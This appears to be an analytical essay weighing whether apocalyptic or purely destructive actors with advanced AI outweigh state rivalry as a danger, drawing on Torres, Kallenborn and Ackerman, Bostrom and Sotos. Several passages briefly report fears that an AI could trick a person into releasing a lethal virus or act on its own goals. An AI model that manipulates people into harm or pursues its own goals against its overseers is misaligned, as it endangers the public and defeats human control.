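# Superintelligence in the hands of apocalyptic or purely destructive actors, compared with the danger of rivalry between states

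## The claim, its terms and who has made it

Most writing on artificial intelligence and international security is about whether the United States or China will build the most capable systems, and whether their rivalry could end in war. Some writers think this focus is misplaced and that the gravest danger is a cult, a small group or a single person who wants mass death and gets hold of a very capable AI. The strongest reply is that states remain the larger danger. On this view, governments will have the best systems and already have armies and nuclear weapons, while people who want mass death are few, usually badly organised and unlikely to obtain an advanced AI, make it obey and keep it running.

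Much policy depends on which danger is greater. If small groups are the main danger, the United States and China share an enemy, and they help it by racing each other to release stronger models. If states are the main danger, agreement between the two governments about their own weapons and AI programmes matters most, and talk of a common enemy may distract from it.

### The terms

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. By common agreement, it does not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work, though some authors use the term to include superintelligence. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society and one of the claim's main proponents, described AGI as roughly as smart as the average person in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth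 of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a podcast episode of mid-2026. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China* (September 2025), the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman uses superintelligence to mean a system that is smarter than any human could ever be and can also make itself smarter. These differences matter because a machine as clever as an average office worker would give a murderer very different capabilities from one that out-thinks every living scientist.

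AI systems in late 2026 are already very strong in some areas, but superintelligence is still hypothetical, whether in the hands of a cult or a government. The researcher Kyle Chan writes in *AI risks from non-state actors* (2026) that several hundred dollars buys access to models that reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and program better than all but the best humans. In May 2026 the leading American developers Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting the distribution of their newest models because the models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Friedman reported in The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026). By the end of the year OpenAI was claiming solutions to 370 mathematical problems that had seemed out of reach, according to RMF24's *Te dwa zjawiska zdefiniują 2027 rok*, a Polish broadcaster's account of a forecast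 in *The Economist*, which still treated super-powerful intelligence as something to come.

A destructive actor is a person or group whose aim is mass death or the end of civilisation, rather than a means to power, money or territory. An apocalyptic actor is a destructive actor who believes that only destruction can save or renew the world. These definitions exclude nearly everyone police and armies normally deal with. A ransomware gang needs victims who can pay and a currency that holds its value. An insurgent army needs a population to govern. Most terrorists kill to frighten an audience and influence a government, so they need both to survive the attack. Any of these people might do terrible things with AI, and some might kill far more people than they intended, but each has a reason to limit the destruction. Some groups are harder to classify, and the usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the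 Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995.

A non-state actor is an individual, group or network that does not act for a government. The term is much wider than "destructive actor": Chan uses it for lone individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations alike. A destructive actor could also, in principle, be a head of government. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese participants who replied to Chan in the same collection, objected to drawing too firm a line between state and non-state actors, because models, data, cloud computing and skilled people constantly cross it and private companies often stand between state regulation and non-state use. Qi also warned against alarm about capability alone, and saw the serious danger in a capable tool combined with weak laboratory oversight, easy access to materials and fragmented regulation.

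State competition is rivalry between governments for military, economic or technological advantage, including a race to build advanced AI. Misuse is harm that a person causes by deliberately directing an AI system to do it, whether that person acts for a government or a cult. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* treats misalignment, where an AI does not try to do what its developer or user wants, as a separate risk from threats between states and threats from non-state actors. But misuse and misalignment can be hard to separate. Michael O'Hanlon's Brookings Institution paper *A vision and policy agenda for a safer world* (December 2025) mentions the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's worry that a badly regulated superintelligence might trick a rogue individual into making and releasing a lethal virus. The word "misuse" does not fit that case, because the AI would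 be using the person.

### The argument step by step

Taken apart, the claim has five steps, and each asks for something particular to be true.

1. Some people want mass death. At any given time there must be at least a few people who have this goal and would act on it, as opposed to people who only talk about it.
2. AI will put the means within their reach. They must be able to obtain a capable system, get it to do as they ask, carry the plan out in the physical world and get past defenders who have AI too.
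3. Threats of retaliation do not restrain them. They must either not mind dying or expect that nobody will trace the attack to them.
4. Threats of retaliation do restrain states. Leaders must go on fearing a counter-blow, through crises, accidents and an AI race, enough to keep a war on a comparable scale unlikely.
5. So these people are the greater danger. The chance that any of them succeeds, multiplied by the deaths that would follow, must exceed the same product for states.

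The conclusion does not follow without estimates of how likely each kind of catastrophe is. An actor nobody can deter may be unable to do any harm, and a government that nearly always holds back may still fail to do so once. If, to use invented figures, a catastrophic war has a 1 per cent chance of starting in a given year, and all destructive actors together have a 0.01 per cent chance of causing something equally bad, then states are a hundred times the larger danger, even though deterrence works only on states. If the destructive actors' chance is 5 per cent instead, they are the larger danger. People who favour a high figure for destructive actors usually point out that there are billions of individuals and only about two hundred states, which is part of the worry behind the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world".

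The step about means also involves a trade-off, because a weaker system is easier for a small group to get but can do less for them. A superintelligence might let one person end the world, but its first owners would very probably be large companies or governments with strong reasons to guard it, and they could use it for defence before any cult had a copy. Graylin himself doubts the extreme version of the claim. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that intelligence does not bring omnipotence. A mind with an IQ of a million, shut in a room with nothing but game shows to watch, would have a very limited view of the world, he said, and new knowledge takes experiments, tools and time. His fear of terrorists and hackers rests on systems much closer to today's, which makes his prediction more believable but harder to read as one about the end of civilisation.

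### Who has said it, and how firmly

People who have made the claim publicly mostly speak of "bad actors" in general, and few mean people who want everyone dead. Some rank such actors as a greater danger than states, while others only include them in a list of dangers.

Graylin and the China technology analyst Paul Triolo ranked destructive actors above China as a threat in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*, published in MIT Technology Review on 21 January 2025. Much of the article is about chips. They argued that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones using a small fraction of the computing power, and that American export controls had pushed China towards self-sufficiency. They gave the threat from destructive actors as a further reason to stop racing. They saw the real existential threat as extremist groups and others who would use AI as a weapon with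 little restraint, whereas China has to consider retaliation, as it does with nuclear arms. They wanted the two governments to identify and reduce such threats together.

In mid-2026 Graylin told the podcast's host, James Lindsay, that powerful models in the hands of non-state bad actors are "a much bigger risk than the state-to-state risk". As evidence, he said the great powers have pointed weapons at each other for decades without using them. He expected the same restraint with AI. Even a government that built an all-powerful model, he said, would probably not switch off its rival's power grid the next day, because it would fear escalation. He argued that terrorists and hackers do not care about retribution, and that some may want it. Lindsay answered that hackers want cash. Graylin agreed that bad actors differ and pointed to people working on chemical or biological weapons, who he said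 would consider harm and instability a success in themselves.

Lindsay's objection is a good one. Graylin's list of actors indifferent to retaliation includes thieves as well as people who welcome death, and the description fits only the latter well. Even Graylin's revised example is a person who wants instability, which is far from wanting extinction.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave the fear a name in the BBC's *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'* (February 2025). He imagined a truly evil person who takes over some part of modern life and uses it to harm innocent people, and he spoke of a biological attack. In the same interview he also named "North Korea, or Iran, or even Russia" as countries that might misuse the technology, and he supported American limits on the export of advanced chips. He did not say which worried him more. A month later Nolan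 (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, reported that Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had warned that treating the global AI race like the Manhattan Project could backfire, which is a fear about states. Bin Laden is an awkward model for a purely destructive actor, because he had political and religious aims that required the world to survive.

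Friedman has returned to the subject repeatedly, and his emphasis has shifted. In his September 2025 column, he argued that AI "super-empowers" bad people, who will destabilise America and China long before the two countries fight each other. The claim is as much about which danger comes first as about which is worse. He compared the spread of AI to a world where everyone owns a nuclear bazooka and nobody is held back by mutually assured destruction (the knowledge that an attack would bring one's own ruin). But the people he listed were thieves, scam artists, hackers, drug dealers, terrorists and misinformation warriors, and only the terrorists could plausibly include someone who wants mass death. The closest he came to describing a destructive actor was an unnamed "malicious entity" that poisons every seed in a farming region.

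Friedman's New York Times column of May 2026, written the week before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, concentrated on cyberattacks. He wrote that two men in a cave with a laptop, the latest models and a satellite link could attack any society's critical infrastructure. Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft who regularly advises Friedman on AI, argued that deterrence restrains China and the United States. Each had planted malicious software in the other's networks, but each knew that if it took down the other's electricity grid it would lose its own. The "small, malign actors" Friedman described face no such check. He included small nation-states among them, however, so even this column does not separate governments from everyone else.

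In September 2026, Friedman mentioned rogue actors briefly in *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, but gave far more of the column to AI that acts on its own and to companies and governments he did not trust to control it. The Argentine newspaper *La Nación* ran the column as *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* (Friedman, 2026), a headline that put control of AI above the US–China rivalry but left open whether a cult is more dangerous than a state. In *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China*, published in Spanish in November, Friedman (2026) expects both countries to grasp the scale of the opportunity and the threat in 2027. The Global Times' *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?* retells Friedman's argument and lists the common enemies that AI creates as scammers, hackers and models that could spin out of control.

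O'Hanlon is the least committed to the ranking. He wrote in December 2025 that the American fixation on great-power conflict obscures other existential threats, above all the use of AI and modern microbiology as weapons by bad actors. That doesn't mean those threats are larger, and his own programme begins with territorial disputes such as those over Taiwan and Ukraine. He starts there because a nuclear war between the great powers may leave no long-term future to protect, and because governments with an incentive to use AI against each other cannot properly cooperate on AI safety. Graylin draws comfort from the decades without a nuclear exchange, but O'Hanlon thinks that record is no reason for complacency. In his 2026 reply to Chan, he endorsed most of Chan's proposals for keeping AI from malicious non-state actors but asked whether they would be enough. He ended by writing that Taiwan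 and China should, within the lifetimes of most of his readers, find a form of coexistence that both can accept.

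## Who would want to destroy humanity, and how many there are

The philosopher Émile Torres (2016) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the Irish Republican Army could not have won Northern Ireland by ending the human race. Similarly, the Islamic State could not have ruled a Middle East it had destroyed. Torres thinks most governments, including North Korea's, also have goals that human extinction would defeat. The fear that someone would use a superintelligence to destroy humanity therefore depends on people with much rarer motives.

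### The button test

Earlier the same year, Torres, in *Agential Risks* (2016), proposed identifying these people by asking who would deliberately press a "doomsday button" that kills everyone, if such buttons were within everyone's reach. Such a person would have to place no value on their own survival and want every other human dead. The deliberate killing of all or almost all humans is usually called omnicide. Al-Qaeda fails the test because it wants to change humanity, and most suicide bombers fail because they die so that their own people can live.

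Torres then listed five kinds of agent that might deliberately ruin humanity's future: a superintelligent machine with its own goals, "idiosyncratic" individuals with private grievances, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Not all of them would press a button that killed everyone. Torres included rogue states because a worldwide tyranny could permanently ruin humanity's prospects while leaving people alive. In the *Bulletin* article, Torres dropped rogue states from the list of possible world-destroyers and added people who want to end all suffering.

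Asking who would press a button that kills everyone, themselves included, isolates motive by making the act effortless. Nobody has to recruit helpers, keep a secret for years or stay committed on days when they feel better about the world, so more people would press the button than would ever try to destroy humanity. But the test misses members of sects who want everyone dead except themselves, and some of the most worrying groups in history were of that kind.

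### The motives

The oldest version of this reasoning comes from apocalyptic religion. Believers hold that the present world is corrupt beyond repair and that a better one will follow its destruction. On this view, killing brings the better world sooner, and the victims lose little because earthly life matters less than what comes after. In *Existential Terrorism*, terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) call this "cathartic utopianism" and find it in extreme strains of Christianity and of Sunni and Shia Islam, in new religious movements, and in groups that expect rescue by beings from space. Many believers, including members of Aum Shinrikyo, have expected a chosen few to survive and rebuild the world. Others accept that all physical life will end and trust that something immortal will remain, and only they would press Torres's button.

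Some radical environmentalists believe that a human life is worth no more than any other creature's. Torres shows how this belief can lead someone to want humanity exterminated. The world's wild vertebrate populations have halved in forty years, Torres writes, and humans are responsible. If one species of cockroach were almost entirely to blame, people would set about exterminating it.

Kallenborn and Ackerman quote the manifesto of the Gaia Liberation Front, which calls humankind a "virus" and a "cancer", and a 1989 appeal in the *Earth First! Journal* for research into a disease that would kill only human beings. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would press a button and sacrifice himself if that would kill millions of people. These were only statements, but *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, Kallenborn and Ackerman's shorter article for the Irregular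 Warfare Initiative, describes a group that had a plan. The members of RISE, in Chicago in the 1970s, wanted to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small cadre of environmentally minded revolutionaries.

Other violent environmentalists wanted something short of mass death. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, hoped to bring down technological civilisation and accepted that people might die as a result. In September 2010 James Lee took hostages in the Discovery Channel's building near Washington. He demanded programmes about reversing civilisation and wanted people to stop having children. Police snipers killed him after several hours. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone, which would have ended humanity without killing anyone.

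Negative utilitarianism is the moral theory that the aim should be to reduce suffering rather than increase happiness. In its strong form, it seems to imply that killing everyone would be right, because nobody would be left to suffer. The philosopher R. N. Smart drew this conclusion in 1958 as an objection to the theory, and he called a person who acted on it a "benevolent world-exploder". In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no non-state actor that had explicitly adopted the theory as its platform.

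A consistent negative utilitarian also has a reason to hold back, because an attack that leaves survivors adds to the suffering it was meant to end. Torres expects such a person to prefer a weapon with a high chance of killing everyone over one that would leave many people injured or bereaved. If that's right, the lack of attacks by negative utilitarians so far is weak evidence of what they would do with better means. They might become dangerous only once they had something like a superintelligence.

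Some people would be driven more by rage than by philosophy. A person who feels humiliated by classmates, a town or an employer may come to hate people in general, decide to die, and want to kill as many others as possible. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe this as murder-suicide on a very large scale. They also mention people with delusions that they have been told to end the world, and people with private belief systems that are internally consistent but make sense to nobody else.

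Torres gives the example of Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who killed twelve students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 and had hoped to match the Oklahoma City bombing. Torres thinks they would have pressed a doomsday button if they had come to hate the whole world as they hated their schoolmates. But by supposing that they hated the whole world, Torres assumes most of what the example is supposed to show. Someone who wants revenge on particular people and wants to be remembered for it needs other people to survive. Torres nonetheless considers this category especially worrying because it probably has the most potential members.

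A person might also want AI to replace humanity, on the grounds that machine minds could be wiser or happier than people and that a world with them and without humans would be better. Neither Torres nor Kallenborn and Ackerman list this motive, though Torres notes that programmers could deliberately build a hostile superintelligence. Someone with this motive would not want to press a button that simply killed everybody, because it would leave no successor. They might not want anyone killed if they expected people to dwindle away in comfort. They count as destructive actors only if they would help an AI kill people, and neither work gives an example of anyone who has tried.

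Kallenborn and Ackerman think a lone individual could want to destroy humanity without holding any particular ideology. They argue that among roughly eight billion people, a few are almost certain to conclude that killing everyone would solve their problems or serve their ambitions. They take reassurance from the fact that one person would find the task much harder than a group would, while a group usually needs a shared belief, and few belief systems support that goal. This is reassuring only as long as a lone attacker needs human helpers, and a sufficiently capable AI might do much of the helpers' work.

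### Believers who do nothing

Far more people hold apocalyptic beliefs than act on them. Torres cites a 2010 Pew Research Center poll in which 41 per cent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. In a 2012 Pew poll, 83 per cent of people in Afghanistan expected the Mahdi, the messianic figure of Islamic prophecy, to return in their lifetimes. Torres sees a large pool of potential future extremists. But the polls are at least as good evidence that such beliefs rarely lead to violence, since tens of millions of Americans expected the Second Coming within forty years and hardly any of them used violence to hasten it.

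Most people with anti-natalist or pessimist views also reject violence. Anti-natalists believe it is wrong to bring new people into existence. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members hope humanity will die out because people stop having children, rejects both violence and coercion, as Torres acknowledges. The usual argument for anti-natalism also gives a reason not to kill. If birth is wrong because it imposes life on someone who never agreed to it, killing a person who wants to live is far worse, because it does greater harm to someone who objects.

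Religious groups that expect the end soon have mostly waited for it or directed violence at their own members. Kallenborn and Ackerman say that believers in passive forms of apocalyptic thought are generally content to prepare while outside forces cause the destruction. In March 1997, thirty-nine members of the Heaven's Gate sect killed themselves to board a spacecraft that they believed was trailing the comet Hale-Bopp. They thought Earth was about to be "recycled". In Uganda, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God killed 778 people after a prophecy failed and its members grew restless. Torres, who takes the threat very seriously, found no notable group that wanted both to die and to kill everyone else.

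The reply is that groups change. Aum Shinrikyo turned to violence after it failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament, so an observer who had classed it as passive a few years earlier would have been badly wrong. Torres also expects apocalyptic movements to multiply. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer has found that they tend to arise under extreme social stress, and Torres expects climate change and rapid technological change to cause a lot of it. More believers would mean more extremists if the extremist share stayed the same, but Torres gives no figures to show whether it does. The historical record still favours the sceptics on organised groups, but it is much less reassuring about individuals who have already decided to die.

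### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old from Twentynine Palms, detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself and destroyed the clinic's building, according to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. The blast damaged buildings on several blocks, according to The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025). Four other people were hurt, but the clinic had no patients that day and all the embryos survived, according to KFF Health News' *Authorities Say Alleged Calif. IVF Clinic Bomber Was Critical Of Procreation*.

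The authorities called Bartkus's attack terrorism and said his writings seemed to express anti-natalist views, according to PBS News' *Authorities say suspect in California fertility clinic car bombing left behind 'anti-pro-life'* (2025). In one recording he allegedly said "Basically I'm anti-life" and described IVF as the epitome of pro-life ideology, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). The Justice Department described his beliefs as pro-mortalism, anti-natalism and "anti-pro-life ideology", which it explained as the view that nobody should be brought into the world without their consent and that it is best not to exist. Pro-mortalists go further than anti-natalists in thinking that people already alive would be better off dead.

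Prosecutors accused Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Kent, Washington, of sending Bartkus materials for explosives and of staying with him for two weeks in January and February, when the pair were "running experiments" in a garage. Park appeared to have posted on an anti-natalist forum for nearly a decade, OPB reported, and in 2016 he wrote about recruiting others to the movement. Relatives told investigators that he had made pro-mortalist statements since high school. Four days after the bombing, he flew to Europe. Polish authorities detained him and sent him back to the United States, where he faced up to fifteen years in prison. According to Cliffipedia's online encyclopaedia entry *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, he died in custody on 24 June 2025, so the allegations against him remain untested.

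According to the Justice Department, records from an AI chat application showed that three days before Park arrived, Bartkus had researched how to make powerful explosions. When officials announced the charge, they did not say what answers the program gave or whether they helped. The attack came nearly four months after that research, and in the meantime Bartkus allegedly hosted Park, who shared his beliefs and sent him supplies. The case is therefore good evidence that a person with such beliefs will turn to AI, but we can't infer much from it about how much difference the AI made.

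Bartkus apparently thought that non-existence was better than life for everybody, and on belief alone he might well have pressed Torres's button. The Justice Department called the bombing suicidal, although OPB reported in June 2025 that investigators had not said whether he intended to die. But he chose a single building, and the US Attorney in Los Angeles, Bilal Essayli, said that investigators thought his ideology was the reason he targeted the clinic, according to the Long Beach Post's *Washington man allegedly motivated by anti-life ideology charged with helping Palm Springs*. An attack on a place that helps to create new lives is what one would expect from an anti-natalist with a grievance, and we can't infer from it whether he would have worked for years towards killing everyone.

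### What the FBI counts

The FBI has a category, "nihilistic violent extremists", that seems to cover people who would want to destroy humanity. The bureau defines them as people moved by hatred of society at large and a desire to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos and destruction, according to the journalist Ken Klippenstein's *Pre-Teen Terrorists*, which quotes the definition. On 18 November 2026 the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, told a House of Representatives committee that the bureau had more than 1,474 such cases pending. Cases had risen by about 85 per cent during the year, according to IANS's *US* (2026). If that percentage refers to pending cases, there were about 800 before the rise. These figures are for investigations, not attacks or convictions.

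Many of the investigations have little to do with ending the world. The FBI is investigating at least 350 American members of 764, an online network that a 15-year-old in Texas founded in 2021. Its members befriend vulnerable people, often children, and then blackmail them into increasingly harmful acts. Klippenstein reports that many of the suspects are minors, some of whom were victims before they joined, and he questions whether "terrorism" is the right word for what they do. Their crimes are terrible, but they depend on having living victims and usually an audience. Some people in the FBI's files may want humanity dead, but we can't tell from the total how many do.

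The 85 per cent growth in cases also does not show that the number of extremists grew by as much. The FBI introduced the category only in 2025 and has since set up a dedicated unit that combines specialists in counterterrorism and in crimes against children. More investigators using a new label will open more cases even if the number of offenders stays the same.

Counting organisations would be no easier. At the November hearing, a congressman asked Raia to name three domestic terrorist organisations. He named 764 and antifa, and later said that the bureau deals with the people in organisations, not the organisations themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Kash Patel Faces Losing His Third FBI Deputy*. The United States has no statutory system for designating domestic terrorist groups, so there is no official list to count.

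### How many there are

Neither Torres nor Kallenborn and Ackerman say how many people or groups would want to destroy humanity. Both papers work from examples, and both include Aum Shinrikyo, Heaven's Gate, Kaczynski and an American militia called the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord. In their shorter article, Kallenborn and Ackerman say that the motivation to wipe out humankind is "by no means common among terrorists". Any estimate of how uncommon it is depends heavily on what one counts.

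| What the actor must want | Who qualifies |
|---|---|
| Everyone dead, themselves included, as a shared aim of a group | No notable group, according to Torres in 2016 |
| Nearly everyone dead, with a chosen few left to start again | RISE, as Kallenborn and Ackerman describe it |
| The end of technological civilisation, with deaths accepted | Kaczynski |
| The collapse of society through chaos and destruction | More than 1,474 pending FBI cases in November 2026, according to IANS |

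Any list of these people is likely to be incomplete. Someone who plans alone and tells nobody leaves no trace until they act. If they kill several people and then themselves, the police will probably record a murder-suicide and never learn that the killer wanted to kill everyone. Plots that fail early may look like ordinary crime. American court records don't disclose the identities of minors, and researchers who work mainly in English will miss groups elsewhere. The most important omission may be the people who, according to Torres, would become dangerous only once world-destroying technology is widely available, because they have had no reason to act yet.

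Lists of people who want to destroy humanity also include some who don't. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto is not reliable evidence of how many members the group had or whether any of them would have hurt anyone. Teenagers online try to shock people by saying they want everyone to die. Leaders of violent movements can use talk of the last days to attract recruits or keep followers loyal after a defeat, while still planning to govern the territory they hold. Researchers looking for apocalyptic terrorists have some incentive to take such statements literally, since they otherwise have only the same handful of cases to study.

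It is reasonable to believe that at least a few people alive today would kill everyone if it were easy. RISE and Bartkus are evidence for this beyond the size of the world's population. The evidence does not show whether there are ten such people or ten thousand, and it shows even less about how many of them have the patience and ability to work towards killing everyone.

The number of destructive actors may also change. Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković warns against treating them as a fixed list. He thinks it more useful to ask what experiences turn someone into such a person, and proposes that life under totalitarianism is an important one. His main illustration comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body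 Problem*, in which Red Guards beat a young scientist's father to death and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel suggests how this might happen, but it isn't evidence of how often it does. If Ćirković is right, governments have some control over how many destructive actors there are, and a repressive state increases the danger from individuals as well as being dangerous itself.

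## How a few people among many could outweigh a few states

Destructive actors, whether they number ten or ten thousand, are a tiny share of humanity and have no armies. But if mass destruction became cheap and easy enough, one of them, or a few hundred acting separately, could do what only a superpower can do now, and they could be a greater danger than governments. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) presents the best-known version of this argument.

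### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, which stand for beneficial inventions, and some have been grey, which stand for harmful ones and mixed blessings. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck and points out that a technology cannot be un-invented.

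His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns. Governments can't reliably solve problems that need all of them to cooperate, especially where national security is at stake. And human motives vary widely. Many people mostly pursue their own interests, while a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation.

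Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could survive either, so the hypothesis covers many attacks that someone trying to kill everyone would consider failures.

Bostrom illustrates the danger with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Others would have worked it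 out anyway, and soon any inventive science student could have. Governments might have closed physics departments, confiscated glass and raided people's homes. Bostrom thinks that nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just wanted to see what would happen would still have destroyed many cities, though few of them would have wanted everyone dead.

Bostrom defines a Type-1 vulnerability as a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can meet this definition even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years, because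 one success anywhere would be enough to end it.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any threat. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide, and he thinks only very intensive policing could contain them. He gives no data for the figure. He regards the truth of his vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

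### Multiplying small chances

The argument depends on how small chances add up. Let N be the number of actors, p the chance that each of them causes a catastrophe in a given year, and T the number of years. One actor gets through one year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If the actors are independent, all of them get through all the years with probability (1 − p)^(NT). The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

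1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

When this chance is small, it is approximately N × p × T. A thousand actors with a one-in-a-million chance each are therefore about as dangerous as a single actor with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

Some invented figures show how individuals could outweigh states. Suppose 1,000 people are drawn to mass death and have enough skill to make use of an advanced AI. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance that at least one does so within thirty years is about 26 per cent. Suppose also that five states each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing an equally bad catastrophe, which gives a combined chance of about 14 per cent over the same period. Each state is a hundred times as dangerous as each individual, but the individuals together are the larger danger. With 500 individuals the two dangers would be equal, and with fewer the states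 would be the larger one.

The figure for states is at least loosely connected to history. Five states, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, would have about a one-in-three chance of causing one over eighty years. According to Bostrom, President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in two and one in three. Bostrom adds that some prominent scholars think the risk of nuclear war has always been very low. There is no comparable record for individuals with a superintelligence, so the 1 in 100,000 figure is a guess.

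The physician John Sotos used the same arithmetic to ask why astronomers have found no other civilisations. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, calls the number of individuals, groups or states with the means to end civilisation E, and the yearly chance that each will use it P. The probability that the civilisation still exists after y years is:

C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

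Setting C(y) to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, which is about 0.7 / (E × P) years when P is small. Sotos includes in E only people who can both make or obtain a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. For nuclear weapons he therefore puts E at about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a median survival time of 1,000 years, each leader's yearly P could be no more than 0.00035.

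To see how large E might become for biotechnology, Sotos searched the medical database PubMed for work on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found 585,004 papers with about 1.56 million different author names, nearly 180,000 of which appeared on five or more papers. He says far fewer people were engineering organisms, but thinks a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. If each of those people had a one in ten million chance a year of ending civilisation, its median survival time would be about 700 years, but the chance of it ending would reach 1 per cent within ten years. He also imagines hospitals employing a million people to engineer viruses for their patients. Keeping the ten-year risk at 1 per cent would then require P to be below one in a billion, which he thinks may be impossible given human nature.

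Sotos's P covers every reason someone might trigger the technology, including hatred, greed, stupidity and badly designed equipment. His results therefore support the general point that giving very destructive power to many people is dangerous, but they don't show how much of the danger comes from people who want destruction. He also assumes that the technology never fails and that its first use ends civilisation.

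In an earlier model, which Cooper published in 2013 and Sotos generalised, each attack kills about half the population. Cooper started with ten billion people, each with a one in ten million chance a year of launching an attack, and found that extinction took 8,000 years on average. Those figures also imply about a thousand attacks in the first year, which makes the long average much less reassuring. Humanity presumably lasts so long in the model because the early attacks leave few people alive to launch more.

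### Five conditions for one catastrophe

A single number for p hides several different obstacles. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on how AI could cause civilisation to fail, each step on the way to a catastrophe needs its own evidence. The same approach is useful for p. The chain below is only bookkeeping and comes from no published model. In a given year, a person must:

1. want mass death enough to begin,
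2. obtain a sufficiently capable AI system,
3. get it to do what they ask,
4. carry the plan out in the physical world, and
5. get past the defences.

The value of p is the product of the five probabilities, each of which assumes that the person has met the earlier conditions. If each is 1 in 10, p is 1 in 100,000, as in the example above. Changing just one of them can greatly change p.

| Change to the chain | p for each actor, per year | Chance of catastrophe over 30 years, with 1,000 actors | Actors needed to match the five states |
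|---|---|---|---|
| None: all five links at 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 26% | 500 |
| One link rises to 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 78% | 100 |
| One link falls to 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 3% | 5,000 |
| One link falls to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.3% | 50,000 |
| One link is impossible | 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

Halving the value of any link halves the product, so someone who thinks developers will guard their best systems well can reach the same low estimate as someone who thinks defenders will nearly always win. Each needs to be right about only one link, while people who think the danger is high have to be right that no link is close to zero.

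A long chain isn't in itself evidence that p is small. Anyone able to steal a closely guarded AI system is probably also good at getting it to work, so the later links may be much more likely for the few people who get that far. If the last three links each had a probability of 1 in 2 and the first two stayed at 1 in 10 each, p would be 1 in 800. With 1,000 such people, a catastrophe would be almost certain within a few years.

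Estimates can also easily count the same condition twice. Sotos's E includes everyone with the means, so his P has to account for the rarity of the motive. An estimate that starts from a count of destructive actors already accounts for most of that rarity and should not multiply by it again.

### Actors with something in common

The formula treats every actor as independent, but real actors often aren't. A cult with 1,000 members and one plan is closer to one actor than to a thousand. If the 1,000 people in the example belonged to ten groups, and each group had only an individual's chance of success, the thirty-year risk would fall from 26 per cent to 0.3 per cent. A group would probably have a better chance than an individual, so the risk would fall by less than this.

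Ćirković thinks that even a Type-1 catastrophe probably requires some minimum number of people who coordinate with one another. If so, isolated individuals would pose no danger, however many there were. This is a good objection when an attack requires several people, but it is weaker against "easy nukes", where hundreds of people could each destroy a city without ever having met. Actors can also raise the risk by influencing each other. Bostrom expects that after one such attack, everyone would know that one person could do this, and more people would choose to do it.

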